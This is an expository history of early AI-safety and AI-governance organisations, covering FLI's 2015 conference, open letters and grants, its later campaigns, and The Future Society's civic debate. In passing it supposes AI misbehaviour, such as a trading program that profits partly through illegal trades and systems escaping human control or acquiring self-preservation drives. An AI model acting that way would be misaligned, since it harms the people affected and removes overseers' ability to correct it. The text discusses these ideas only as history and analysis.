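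At FLI's opening event, held at MIT, the actor Alan Alda chaired a discussion of the benefits and risks of technology. The panelists were a synthetic biologist, a geneticist, an economist, a Nobel prize-winning physicist and Tallinn, so AI was clearly not the only subject. In 2015 FLI also met biologists to discuss engineered diseases and supported research into which companies and investors profit from new nuclear weapons.

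As an outreach group, FLI could approach people who might have turned down MIRI or FHI. MIRI had its own mathematical programme, and some AI researchers were afraid of being linked with it. FHI's director had written a much-disputed book. A professor who accepted an invitation from either could seem to be taking sides, whereas FLI had no theory of its own for a guest to endorse. It also had no research team that needed grants, which made it a more natural choice to distribute money among competing applicants.

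The institute was not entirely neutral, since Tallinn helped to fund MIRI too. Its reliance on volunteers kept expenses low, but Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) called the arrangement "somewhat risky in general".

Much of FLI's work was persuasion. *2015*, FLI's review of its year, reports that Richard Mallah ran a booth at a large machine learning conference and talked to hundreds of researchers about safety (Conn, 2015). Krakovna arranged dinners where grant winners could meet others in the field. In London, FLI and CSER held an event where many members of parliament heard Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and others discuss AI safety.

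### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from Tallinn and CSER. About 80 people attended.

The organisers gave mainstream scientists a large part in planning the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific committee, including the three founders of DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and the president of the main international AI conference. Tegmark was the only FLI founder on the committee, and no member was from MIRI or FHI. AI researchers invited to the conference would have recognised most of the names.

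People from MIRI and FHI attended, and some of them spoke. Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, gave a talk in the same session. Other guests included Google's general counsel, several economists and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who later co-founded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation of AI risks when it heard about the conference, and sent Howie Lempel, who led its work on global catastrophic risks.

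FLI admitted no journalists, and participants could not share anyone's talk or remarks without that person's permission. FLI called this the Chatham House Rule, but its version was stricter than the usual one, which lets people repeat what they heard if they do not identify the speaker. A company's researcher could therefore admit to being worried about AI without newspapers reporting it. Many speakers later put their slides online.

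The programme approached superintelligence gradually. Saturday began with talks on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and the long-term future, followed by a session on jobs. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. Bostrom and Musk both spoke in the late-afternoon session on the "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Monday covered law and ethics. The organisers pointed out that if driverless cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers could expect 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved. On the first two days, participants had more than two hours free after lunch for small groups and the beach.

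Conn wrote that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter in favour of timely research on making AI more robust and beneficial. The agreement was modest and left open whether human-level AI would come soon or whether an intelligence explosion was possible.

It is hard to say how many people the conference persuaded. FLI had chosen the guests, and because of the confidentiality rule, most accounts come from people who wanted the event to succeed. But dozens of prominent computer scientists had now publicly supported this kind of research, which few had done before.

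### The open letter, and what a signature meant

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who was then at FHI, wrote the first drafts of the letter and of a longer document on research priorities. FLI published both shortly after the conference.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is only a few paragraphs long. It begins with progress in areas such as speech recognition and driverless cars. Once a technique makes money, even a small improvement is worth a lot, so companies invest more and progress continues. The benefits could be huge and might even include an end to disease and poverty.

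AI researchers had mostly developed techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". A method for finding the best plan, for example, works equally well whether the aim is good or terrible. The signatories wanted researchers to work on the aim too, so that increasingly capable systems would do what people want. They expected this work to require economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

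The letter refers only to "potential pitfalls" and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The attached document mentions research on superintelligent machines and rapid self-improvement, among many other topics. It describes this research only as something other projects had considered potentially valuable for keeping AI under control in the long term.

People could therefore sign the letter for very different reasons. An engineer who wanted safer driverless cars could agree with every sentence in it and still dismiss Bostrom's book.

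In the 2015 overview now on Coefficient Giving's website, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they were uncertain how far the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. They argued that there was reason for concern either way. If the signatories did mean to support it, many highly qualified people took the problem seriously. If not, their signing without a public disclaimer suggested that people well placed to examine the risk had not given it much thought.

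The second half of this argument is weak. People often sign a general statement without commenting on every item in an attachment, and some signatories had thought about the risk and dismissed it. One was Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) describes a symposium that December at which he said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant and could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. He may have been wrong, since by Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis nobody would need to build one in, but he had considered the question. Oren Etzioni, who later ran the poll on superintelligence, also signed.

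The signatures were better evidence for the letter's limited claim that safety research was worth doing. At the same symposium, Legg described AI safety as "both overblown and underemphasized" and argued that preparing early was the responsible thing to do. Even Andrew Ng said he was glad that other people worked on such questions. Conn got the impression that the panellists disagreed mostly about when to start. She worked for FLI, so she had a reason to hear agreement, but Ng's remark supports her impression.

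The letter eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading figures in deep learning, signed it, as did Stephen Hawking, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Reporters concentrated on the famous names. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called even the gloomiest part of the letter "not ominous at all" and accused BBC News of publishing a falsehood about it.

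### How FLI gave away Musk's money

At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI was to pass the money on to researchers, an arrangement called regranting. It planned to award about $6 million in the first round.

*January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) announced that applications for FLI's grants opened on 22 January. Dewey did much of the administration. FLI offered grants for projects run by individuals or small teams, and for new centres on policy and forecasting. AI experts reviewed nearly 300 applications, and FLI invited some of the applicants to a second round. On the reviewers' advice, it told those applicants that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. A panel met in late June to choose the winners, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, which went to about one applicant in eight.

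Open Philanthropy's Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, and they concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its representatives attended the panel's meeting and then settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about a sixth of the $7 million, although Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, counted all of it as part of Musk's donation.

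The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which FLI had to spend at $2 million a year for three years. FLI could spend the whole sum only if every project lasted three years. If the panel committed the full $2 million for the first year and $150,000 of it went to a one-year project, $150,000 would go unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy could fund shorter projects with its grant, and its staff persuaded several applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

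### What the money paid for

The awards went to computer scientists, lawyers, economists and specialists in policy. These are some of the projects:

| Subject | Project | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Learning what people want, partly by watching what they do | Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, in separate projects |
| Value alignment | Keeping superintelligent systems in line with human interests | Benya Fallenstein, MIRI |
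| Transparency | Getting AI systems to explain their decisions | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Robustness | Detecting and explaining unusual situations | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State University |
| Uncertainty | More reliable estimates of probability for autonomous systems | Stefano Ermon, Stanford University |
| Economics | Keeping AI's economic effects beneficial | Michael Webb, Stanford University |
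| Law | Liability for harm done by autonomous machines | A group of researchers |
| Weapons | Keeping AI-driven weapons under human control | Heather Roff |
| Policy | A joint research centre on AI policy | Oxford and Cambridge |

Veloso wanted people to be able to ask a machine why it had done something. Vanian gave the example of a program that makes an impressive profit trading shares, partly through illegal trades. Its owners may not realise this from the results alone, but if the program can explain its trades, they have a chance to notice the illegal ones and stop them.

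Dietterich's project was about detecting when a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on, which can make it behave strangely. For example, a driverless car that has learned to drive only in sunshine may misread a road covered in snow. Ideally, the car would drive just as well in the snow, but recognising that something was wrong and stopping would be nearly as useful. This was one of the subjects Open Philanthropy found most promising, because an advanced system will almost certainly meet situations that its designers did not foresee.

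The liability project was outside computer science. If a driverless car runs a red light, it isn't obvious whom to fine under traffic law, since nobody was driving. The owner, the manufacturer and the programmers might all be partly responsible. How the law divides responsibility affects safety as well as fairness. Manufacturers who have to pay for every accident may keep a car off the road even if it would kill fewer people than human drivers do, but they have less reason to be careful if they never have to pay.

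Dewey compared the researchers to the staff of a nuclear power plant, where some engineers try to make the reactor more efficient and others make sure it does not blow up. He told Vanian that companies such as Google and Baidu were already paying for plenty of the first kind of work in AI.

### How well did the competition work?

Open Philanthropy was impressed by the applications and happy with the panel's choices. It thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring university computer scientists or people already working on AI safety. It also considered this the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject.

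Open Philanthropy also had complaints, most of which it considered minor. Some applicants couldn't tell what kinds of research were eligible. FLI would pay no more than 15% for a university's overheads, and applicants didn't know whether they should negotiate this with their institutions. The hint about keeping requests below $100,000 made things worse, because a long application for a modest grant is a poor use of a professor's time. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask why, but thought the withdrawals might help explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning. The shortage looks more serious in hindsight, since deep learning went on to produce the most capable AI systems.

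FLI was also in an awkward position because it both advised Open Philanthropy and raised funds. After the first round, it polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals themselves and generally liked them, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate. They did not accuse FLI of hiding anything, and they had received all the proposals and the panel's written reports.

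The field was so small that nearly everyone knew each other. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to the funder, five had worked for FHI or been associated with it, and two proposals came on behalf of MIRI, whose director shared a house with two of GiveWell's analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. An outsider would have had reason to wonder whether these ties influenced the decision, though they don't show that anybody chose badly.

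There is no well-known later evaluation of the 37 projects as a group. The winners had to report to FLI once a year, and Open Philanthropy planned to follow their publications and write about their progress. But it did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects were succeeding, because it hoped mainly for a larger and better research field many years later. It also thought some winners would have found money elsewhere. The competition did show that respected academics would apply for money to work on AI safety, which nobody had really tested before.

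### The letter on autonomous weapons

After its January letter asking for research, FLI published another in July 2015 that called for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Such weapons can choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, presented the letter at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires.

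More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed the open letter on autonomous weapons by the end of 2015, along with over 17,000 other people. LeCun and Etzioni both signed, which is consistent with their doubts about superintelligence, because a drone can kill the wrong person without being very intelligent.

Sam Wallace, a former American army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, wrote a response with Russell and Walsh, and in *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) he thanked Wallace for bringing the argument into the open. Others worried that a ban would damage AI research and national security. Russell and Tegmark replied that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both sciences had flourished since. They added that President Nixon had considered the ban on biological weapons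 good for American security.

The comparison is a good answer to the fear that a ban would hurt research, but it is less helpful for judging whether a ban would work. Inspectors can look for a stockpile of nerve gas, whereas an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may look identical and differ only in their software.

### The charge of alarmism

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technological progress, made the most persistent complaints. In June 2015 its president, Robert Atkinson, appeared on a panel with Russell, Veloso and Nate Soares of MIRI, and agreed that researchers should start building in precautions. But according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), he objected to dwelling on "doomsday scenarios". He feared that frightened voters and officials might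 cut research budgets or hold the technology back, depriving the public of the medical advances and higher wages that AI could bring.

ITIF gave a satirical annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms, for the year's worst opposition to technology. In December, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse and, separately, supporters of a ban on "killer robots". The alarmists won in January with 27% of a public vote among ten candidates. Atkinson named Musk and Hawking, but conceded in the announcement by ITIF (2016) that neither was personally a Luddite. He also admitted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did. He objected to remarks such as Musk's warning that AI researchers were "summoning the demon".

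Russell and Tegmark had already replied on Christmas Eve, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the two letters, and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computer science and control theory, had also warned about machines more capable than people. Calling such people Luddites, they argued, made the word meaningless. ITIF considered it beyond debate that such machines were "a long, long way off". Russell and Tegmark answered that researchers' estimates ranged from fairly soon to never, and that even a distant problem might take decades to solve. They thought a serious accident would damage public confidence in AI more than research on preventing one would.

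They also said that investment in AI had never been higher, and figures from within ITIF support them. Daniel Castro and Joshua New, of ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, reported in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that American venture capital for AI companies rose from $757 million in 2013 to $2.18 billion in 2014 and $2.39 billion in 2015. Growth slowed sharply in 2015, the year of the open letters, and nobody can know what investors would have done without the letters. But there was no sign of the collapse in funding that Atkinson feared.

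Castro and New still called worries about AI "both wrong and harmful to societal progress". They thought the most dramatic fears depended on the belief that human-level AI was feasible, imminent and impossible to control, but Russell and Tegmark had not claimed that it was imminent. ITIF's *It's Going to Kill Us and Other Myths* (2016) compared AI systems to shovels and tractors, tools that serve people. Russell was concerned about AI's ability to work out its own way to reach a goal, which a tractor doesn't have.

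ITIF's complaints about alarmism in 2015 were about individuals, mainly Musk, rather than FLI itself. Gizmodo Australia traced the complaints to FLI's January letter and defended the signatories, but described the letter as a warning that AI might escape human control and become an apocalyptic threat. The letter contains no such warning. ITIF had a reasonable case against some of Musk's phrases, but a poor one against the letter he signed. However, FLI gained a great deal from the fame of Musk and Hawking, and its newsletters proudly listed the letter's press coverage.

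### From conferences to campaigns

FLI continued to bring researchers together, including at Asilomar in California in 2017 and in Puerto Rico again in 2019. But it increasingly spoke to the public and to governments. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons. By 2020 it was lobbying the European Union, with an open letter urging officials not to weaken their plans to regulate AI.

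This time ITIF attacked FLI by name. *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020) argued that Europe's existing laws on product safety, liability and discrimination already covered most uses of AI, and that officials could amend them when a real problem appeared. This was a respectable case for waiting, since nobody could have written sensible rules for social media in 1995, before it existed. ITIF was less convincing when it said that AI had an extremely low chance of becoming anything like intelligent in the foreseeable future. It quoted the scientist Gary Marcus on the limits of the systems of the time, but less than three years later Marcus signed FLI's call for a pause.

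In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's original gift. The same year it announced a new $25 million grants programme with money from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. It could now pay professional staff and work on laws for years at a time. It successfully argued that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

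The institute's grantmaking caused one serious embarrassment. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark said that FLI had discovered the newspaper's views in later checks and immediately withdrawn the offer.

In March 2023, FLI published the open letter that made it famous outside the field. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk, Wozniak and Bengio signed it, as they had signed FLI open letters in 2015. The leading developers ignored the letter, as Musk had predicted.

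As in 2015, the signatories did not all want the same thing. Marcus was thinking mainly of dangers such as AI-generated propaganda. Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company, signed even though he doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. The Center for Data Innovation responded by calling for faster AI development in ITIF's *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023). People who wanted more restraint on AI companies also criticised the letter. Margaret Mitchell, co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models that FLI had cited, said that ignoring the harm AI was already doing was a privilege some people did not have.

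In the autumn of 2025 FLI published its next demand, a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would have no time limit and would remain until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. Aguirre thought the technology might be only a year or two away. By 2026 FLI had counted 134,015 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

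In March 2026 FLI organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its supporters also wanted safety tests before companies released AI products to consumers, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it, and by September more than a million people had signed. FLI now had over 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Also in March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or partners).

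## What was The Future Society at Harvard Kennedy School?

The Future Society (TFS) was a small policy group founded by students in 2014 at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's school of government. Its founders saw AI as a new industrial revolution and wanted governments to prepare for its effects on jobs, education and inequality. TFS mostly tried to advise officials, whereas FLI had set out to win over AI researchers and later the public. TFS's biggest project of the period was an online debate with about 2,200 participants. TFS paid little attention to superintelligence at first, but later became a much richer organisation that advised governments on advanced AI.

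### A Harvard group becomes a separate non-profit

Before Harvard, TFS co-founder Nicolas Miailhe was regional director for South Asia at Safran Sagem, an aerospace and defence company. According to Tufts Global Leadership, the group was originally called "The Future Society at Harvard Kennedy School", and Miailhe co-founded its AI Initiative in 2015. The AI Initiative's other co-founder, Cyrus Hodes, became its director. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2018), a conversation with Hodes, describes the people involved as students, researchers, alumni and faculty from Harvard and elsewhere, along with business executives.

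TFS's link with Harvard was looser than its name implied. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, in *Nicolas Miailhe*, described Miailhe as a senior visiting research fellow at the university. In *Civic Debate on the Policy Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, RCC Harvard, a Spanish academic centre at the university, advertised the online debate as an initiative of the Kennedy School. But TFS soon became a separate legal entity, whereas FHI belonged to an Oxford faculty that could stop it from hiring. According to later biographies, Miailhe "incubated" TFS at the school. The term, borrowed from start-up companies, fits because Harvard gave the group a place to meet people and a famous name. This did not mean that the university had approved the group's recommendations.

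The separate non-profit was tiny. Its tax filings, listed in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*, start with 2016, when it took in $20,100 and spent nothing. In 2017, the year it launched a debate in five languages, it spent $44,582. MIRI had spent about 37 times as much in 2015. Partners probably covered much of the debate's cost, since one of them supplied the online platform.

Two other organisations had similar names. The World Future Society, a membership body for people interested in the future, was one of TFS's partners in the debate. It dates from 1966, according to Idealist's *World Future Society*. Harvard undergraduates also had a club called the Future Society, whose members were discussing AI in 2012, according to Marshall's *Future Society Meets To Discuss Human Existence*.

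### AI as another industrial revolution

The fullest account of what TFS's founders thought is in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in the City*, a 2017 special issue of the journal *Field Actions Science Reports* that Miailhe edited. In the opening article, *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miailhe and Hodes (2017) attributed recent progress in AI to the combination of very large datasets, machine learning, and cheap computing power that companies could rent over the internet. They expected about a dozen American and Chinese companies to end up controlling AI, because success now depended more on the size of a company's databases than on its code.

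Miailhe and Hodes borrowed their main question from economics. Joseph Schumpeter used the phrase "creative destruction" for the way new industries wipe out old ones, and earlier waves of it had raised incomes and produced jobs that nobody had imagined. Miailhe and Hodes thought AI might do the same, or might instead bring "destructive creation" and mass unemployment, depending largely on how quickly it spread. In a second article, *The Policy Challenges of Automation*, Miailhe added that government policy could influence the result.

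Economists disagreed widely about how many jobs were at risk from automation, partly because they counted different things. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had looked at whole occupations and concluded that 47% of American jobs were susceptible over the next two decades. A report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks within jobs and put the average at only 9% across 21 countries. A bookkeeper, for example, may do arithmetic that is easy to automate but also spend hours calming angry clients. The consultancy McKinsey expected machines to take over fewer than 5% of occupations completely, though it thought they might do at least 30% of the work in about 60% of occupations.

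Miailhe wanted the early measures to cover the whole economy because nobody could predict which workers would suffer first. He expected AI to shift income from workers to owners of capital, and favoured progressive taxes to correct this. He was wary of a tax on robots alone, which might slow growth and lead to lawsuits. He also warned that raising minimum wages could encourage employers to automate sooner.

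Miailhe did not take sides on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Its supporters considered it simpler and fairer than existing welfare, while its opponents feared that it would discourage work and might even increase inequality. He hoped that a Finnish trial with 2,000 unemployed people would provide better evidence. He was more certain that people who changed jobs several times would need access to credit, health care and pensions that didn't depend on a single employer.

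Much of the article is about retraining. A White House report had estimated that automated vehicles threatened the jobs of 1.3 to 1.7 million American heavy-truck drivers. It also estimated that the United States could retrain another 2.5 million people a year if it spent six times as much on job training, which would only match Germany's spending as a share of national income. Miailhe wanted governments to test retraining programmes and judge them by whether people found work and how much they earned. He also wanted schools to teach future citizens enough about AI to understand the political choices it raised.

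Miailhe's abstract calls for rules to prevent algorithmic discrimination and abuses of privacy, and to ensure control and accountability, but the article does not develop any of these points. Its discussion of jobs is a useful review of what economists and the White House already thought, with few proposals original to TFS.

### Loss of control in the 2017 articles

Miailhe and Hodes gave superintelligence one of the 27 paragraphs in their article. They described an intelligence explosion, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought might come as early as 2045, and called the idea speculative and hotly contested. But they accepted that it could have "potentially existential consequences" and referred readers to Bostrom's book. They recommended a reasonable debate among experts and the public, with transparency and moderation, then excluded superintelligence from the rest of their analysis.

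Miailhe and Hodes also excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, though they had discussed it at somewhat greater length. Experts' forecasts for AGI ranged from ten years to never. Miailhe and Hodes thought its arrival would make the social and economic effects of AI at least ten times larger, and they wanted more research on what those effects would be.

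Both articles also list a loss of control over decision-making alongside mass unemployment. This could mean something ordinary, such as a bank whose staff can't explain why its software refuses certain loans. Neither article discusses an AI system that resists its operators, or how to give such a system the right goals.

The article reasonably left out AGI, since it was about the companies and government budgets of 2017. But this also left out the situation that MIRI and FHI considered most dangerous, which better pensions and schools would do very little to address.

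### The Global Civic Debate

On 7 September 2017, TFS opened what it called a global civic debate on governing the rise of AI. According to IEEE CIS's *Part 1* (2017), the opening webinar featured Hodes, Frank Escoubes of the company Bluenove, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who helped lead work on AI ethics at IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Foresight For Development's *Governing the rise of Artificial Intelligence* gives 31 March 2018 as the debate's closing date.

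Bluenove provided the website, where anyone could read about a theme, write proposals and vote. The site was available in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. One theme was the relationship between people and machines. Participants had to consider how designers could build ethical principles into systems whose workings nobody can see, and how to prevent software from worsening the bias in the human decisions it learns from.

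Community managers kept the discussions going, "insight harvesters" collected useful points from the replies, and others combined these points into summaries. Hodes told The Innovator that TFS presented the summaries at conferences during the debate, including at the United Nations in Geneva and the OECD in Paris. He planned to submit the final report to governments in Europe, Asia, America and the Middle East. TFS also held 21 events, some online, and had 17 partners, including the French data protection authority, the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, FLI, CSER and CFI.

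In September 2018 it published its conclusions as The Future Society's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Participants hoped that AI would help with poverty and climate change, and worried about privacy, unemployment and competition that pushed companies or countries to lower their ethical standards. TFS concluded that people in different societies would expect different things from AI, but that everyone wanted to be able to trust it. These were some of the main recommendations:

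- Governments should have an intergovernmental panel of scientists to assess AI regularly, modelled on the one for climate change.
- A new centre should apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, such as reducing poverty.
- The United States and China should work together more closely on AI.
- International bodies should set technical standards, and governments should explore treaties on subjects such as lethal autonomous weapons.
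- Employers, unions and governments should invest in training throughout people's working lives.

Loss of control was the sixth of seven main findings. TFS wrote that people were afraid of what would happen if humans were no longer in the chain of command, and that AI specialists should consider these anxieties carefully. It also worried that such fears would make the public less willing to accept AI. The seventh finding cited superintelligence as a reason to discuss humanity's place in the world. None of the recommendations dealt specifically with how to keep a very capable system under control.

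Diplomatic Courier's *The Future of AI Governance*, an admiring summary from that October, describes a general remedy of keeping people responsible for important decisions. Doctors could use an AI system's information and still reach their own diagnosis. This works only if the doctors can tell when the system is wrong, a problem Yudkowsky had raised about Karnofsky's tools.

### What 2,200 volunteers can show

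Anyone could join the debate, so the participants were people who had heard about it and cared enough to visit the site. Such a debate is a good way to collect arguments and may reveal a problem or proposal that the organisers had missed, but it can't show how common an opinion is. Most participants might support a treaty on autonomous weapons, for instance, even if most people in their countries opposed one. The published summary does not break the participants down by country, language or occupation, so it is hard even to guess how much they differed from the general public.

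Only 702 of the 2,200 participants wrote anything, and together they produced 1,291 proposals. Even if all 2,074 votes were on these proposals, each received about 1.6 votes on average, far too few to show that the participants as a whole agreed with any particular one.

The number of participants also grew much faster than the number of contributions. In January 2018, Hodes counted over 400 participants and almost 2,500 contributions, including votes and proposals. By the end, TFS had about 1,800 more participants but only about 900 more contributions. If both counts used the same method, at least half of the newcomers neither voted nor proposed anything. They may have read the site or attended an event, which would still have served the aim of informing the public but would not have made them co-authors of the recommendations.

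TFS's claim, in a heading, that trust in AI was "a universal desire" therefore went well beyond its evidence. In the text below the heading, TFS claimed only that the debate community valued trust.

It is also hard to separate the participants' conclusions from the organisers'. The first finding was that the usual idea of AI was obsolete. TFS proposed replacing it with "big data driven, machine learning algorithm-centric, complex socio-technical systems powered by supercomputing", which is very close to how Miailhe and Hodes had explained AI in their article. TFS credited the centre for development goals to the debate community, but a few pages later called it "our proposal". Another finding was about blockchain, the technology of shared digital records behind Bitcoin. Blockchain was extremely fashionable at the time, and Miailhe's special issue had also included an article on it.

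Readers should therefore treat the recommendations as TFS's own, informed by a wide consultation. This doesn't mean that TFS made them up. Participants may have agreed with the organisers, and somebody had to turn more than a thousand proposals into a short document. Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, the debate also gave people a chance to learn about AI before they answered.

### Was it an AI safety organisation?

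TFS hardly qualifies as an AI safety organisation by the definition that fits MIRI and FHI. It did no technical research on value alignment, and in their main article its founders explicitly set human-level AI aside and gave far more space to welfare and training. A government could follow all of Miailhe's advice on automation without becoming better prepared for a machine that worked against its operators.

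There are also reasons to include TFS. Several of its recommendations were relevant to AI strategy, which was part of the field. An international scientific panel could warn governments about dangerous systems. Cooperation between the United States and China could reduce the pressure to deploy such systems before they were safe. Bostrom had a similar concern about laboratories with only a short lead over their rivals. Miailhe and Hodes also accepted that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and thought people should discuss it.

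Open Philanthropy's 2015 list included Stanford's AI100, which had a similar mix of interests, so TFS may be absent only because it was new and little known. The AI Initiative had started that same year.

However, the TFS of 2015 to 2018 is better described as an AI governance organisation with an interest in AI safety. It mentioned the long-term danger from AI, but nearly all its proposals were about more familiar problems.

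### Advising governments

Most accounts of TFS's influence come from TFS itself or from short biographies that its staff probably supplied. Two of its events are some better evidence that officials wanted to hear from it. The debate report came out at an event in the European Parliament on 26 September 2018, organised with Marietje Schaake, a member of the parliament. The programme, also titled *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, included a workshop on machine learning and a panel on global governance. TFS was also running a yearly meeting on AI governance with the government of the United Arab Emirates, first held in Dubai that February.

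Miailhe's work with the OECD was probably more important. The OECD's profile, *Nicolas Miailhe*, lists him as an invited expert in the group that developed its AI Principles, a set of standards for governments and others. He later represented civil society on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings governments and experts together. These roles are good evidence that he had access, but they do not show which parts of the principles, if any, he changed.

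TFS also continued to consult the public. It planned the AI Civic Forum with a group at the Montreal AI institute Mila and another partner, and the forum would combine online discussion with workshops and lessons about AI. According to IEU Monitoring, the second Paris Peace Forum selected the AI Civic Forum as one of 116 projects from over 800 applications.

For several years the organisation was financially fragile. In 2019 two-thirds of its income came from services rather than donations, and it ended the year with debts that exceeded its assets by $11,929. Donations then grew quickly, to $1.9 million in 2022 and nearly $3.3 million in 2024, when services brought in only $40,000. This let TFS choose its subjects with much less concern for what clients would pay for.

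Miailhe stopped running TFS around the end of 2023. The filing for 2024 still lists him as president and co-founder, but his pay fell from $150,000 to $19,000, and it lists Nicolas Moës as executive director. Moës, an economist, had worked on the drafting of the European Union's AI Act and on how officials would enforce it. He also represented Belgium on international and European committees that write technical AI standards. According to SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), he took part in an AI conference held by Singapore's government in April 2025.

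TFS now has staff in the United States and Europe, and works on laws, standards and companies' own policies. In Idealist's *The Future Society*, TFS says its mission is to "align artificial intelligence through better governance" and offers to help governments deal with catastrophic and other risks. TFS uses "align" more broadly than MIRI did, to cover the laws and institutions that govern the companies building AI.

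## What did the new university centres and small research groups add?

Unlike The Future Society, several newcomers stayed inside their universities. Between 2012 and 2016, Cambridge gained two research centres and Berkeley one, and Stanford began a study of AI planned to last a hundred years. Academics could now work on the dangers of advanced AI in more places than FHI, and Berkeley researchers soon developed a new argument for why a machine might let people switch it off. Four smaller groups worked on forecasting, risk analysis, international politics and possible futures worse than extinction.

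### Why Cambridge had two centres

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who later helped to start FLI, announced CSER in November 2012. CSER had a name before it had premises or long-term funding, which may be why lists disagree about its founding year.

CSER's remit covered every serious threat to human survival, so AI was only one of its subjects, alongside others such as engineered diseases and environmental damage. An early article in the South China Morning Post opened with computers destroying their creators and a man-made virus wiping out life, and quoted Rees's view that the main threats to humanity now come from people rather than nature. There is a reasonable case for studying these threats together, because each field requires estimating the chance of an event that has never happened and writing rules for research that is both useful and dangerous.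 But virologists and computer scientists have few technical problems in common.

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a centre concerned only with AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, described a ten-year project under Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. Their partners at other universities were Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) described the centre as a collaboration between the four universities.

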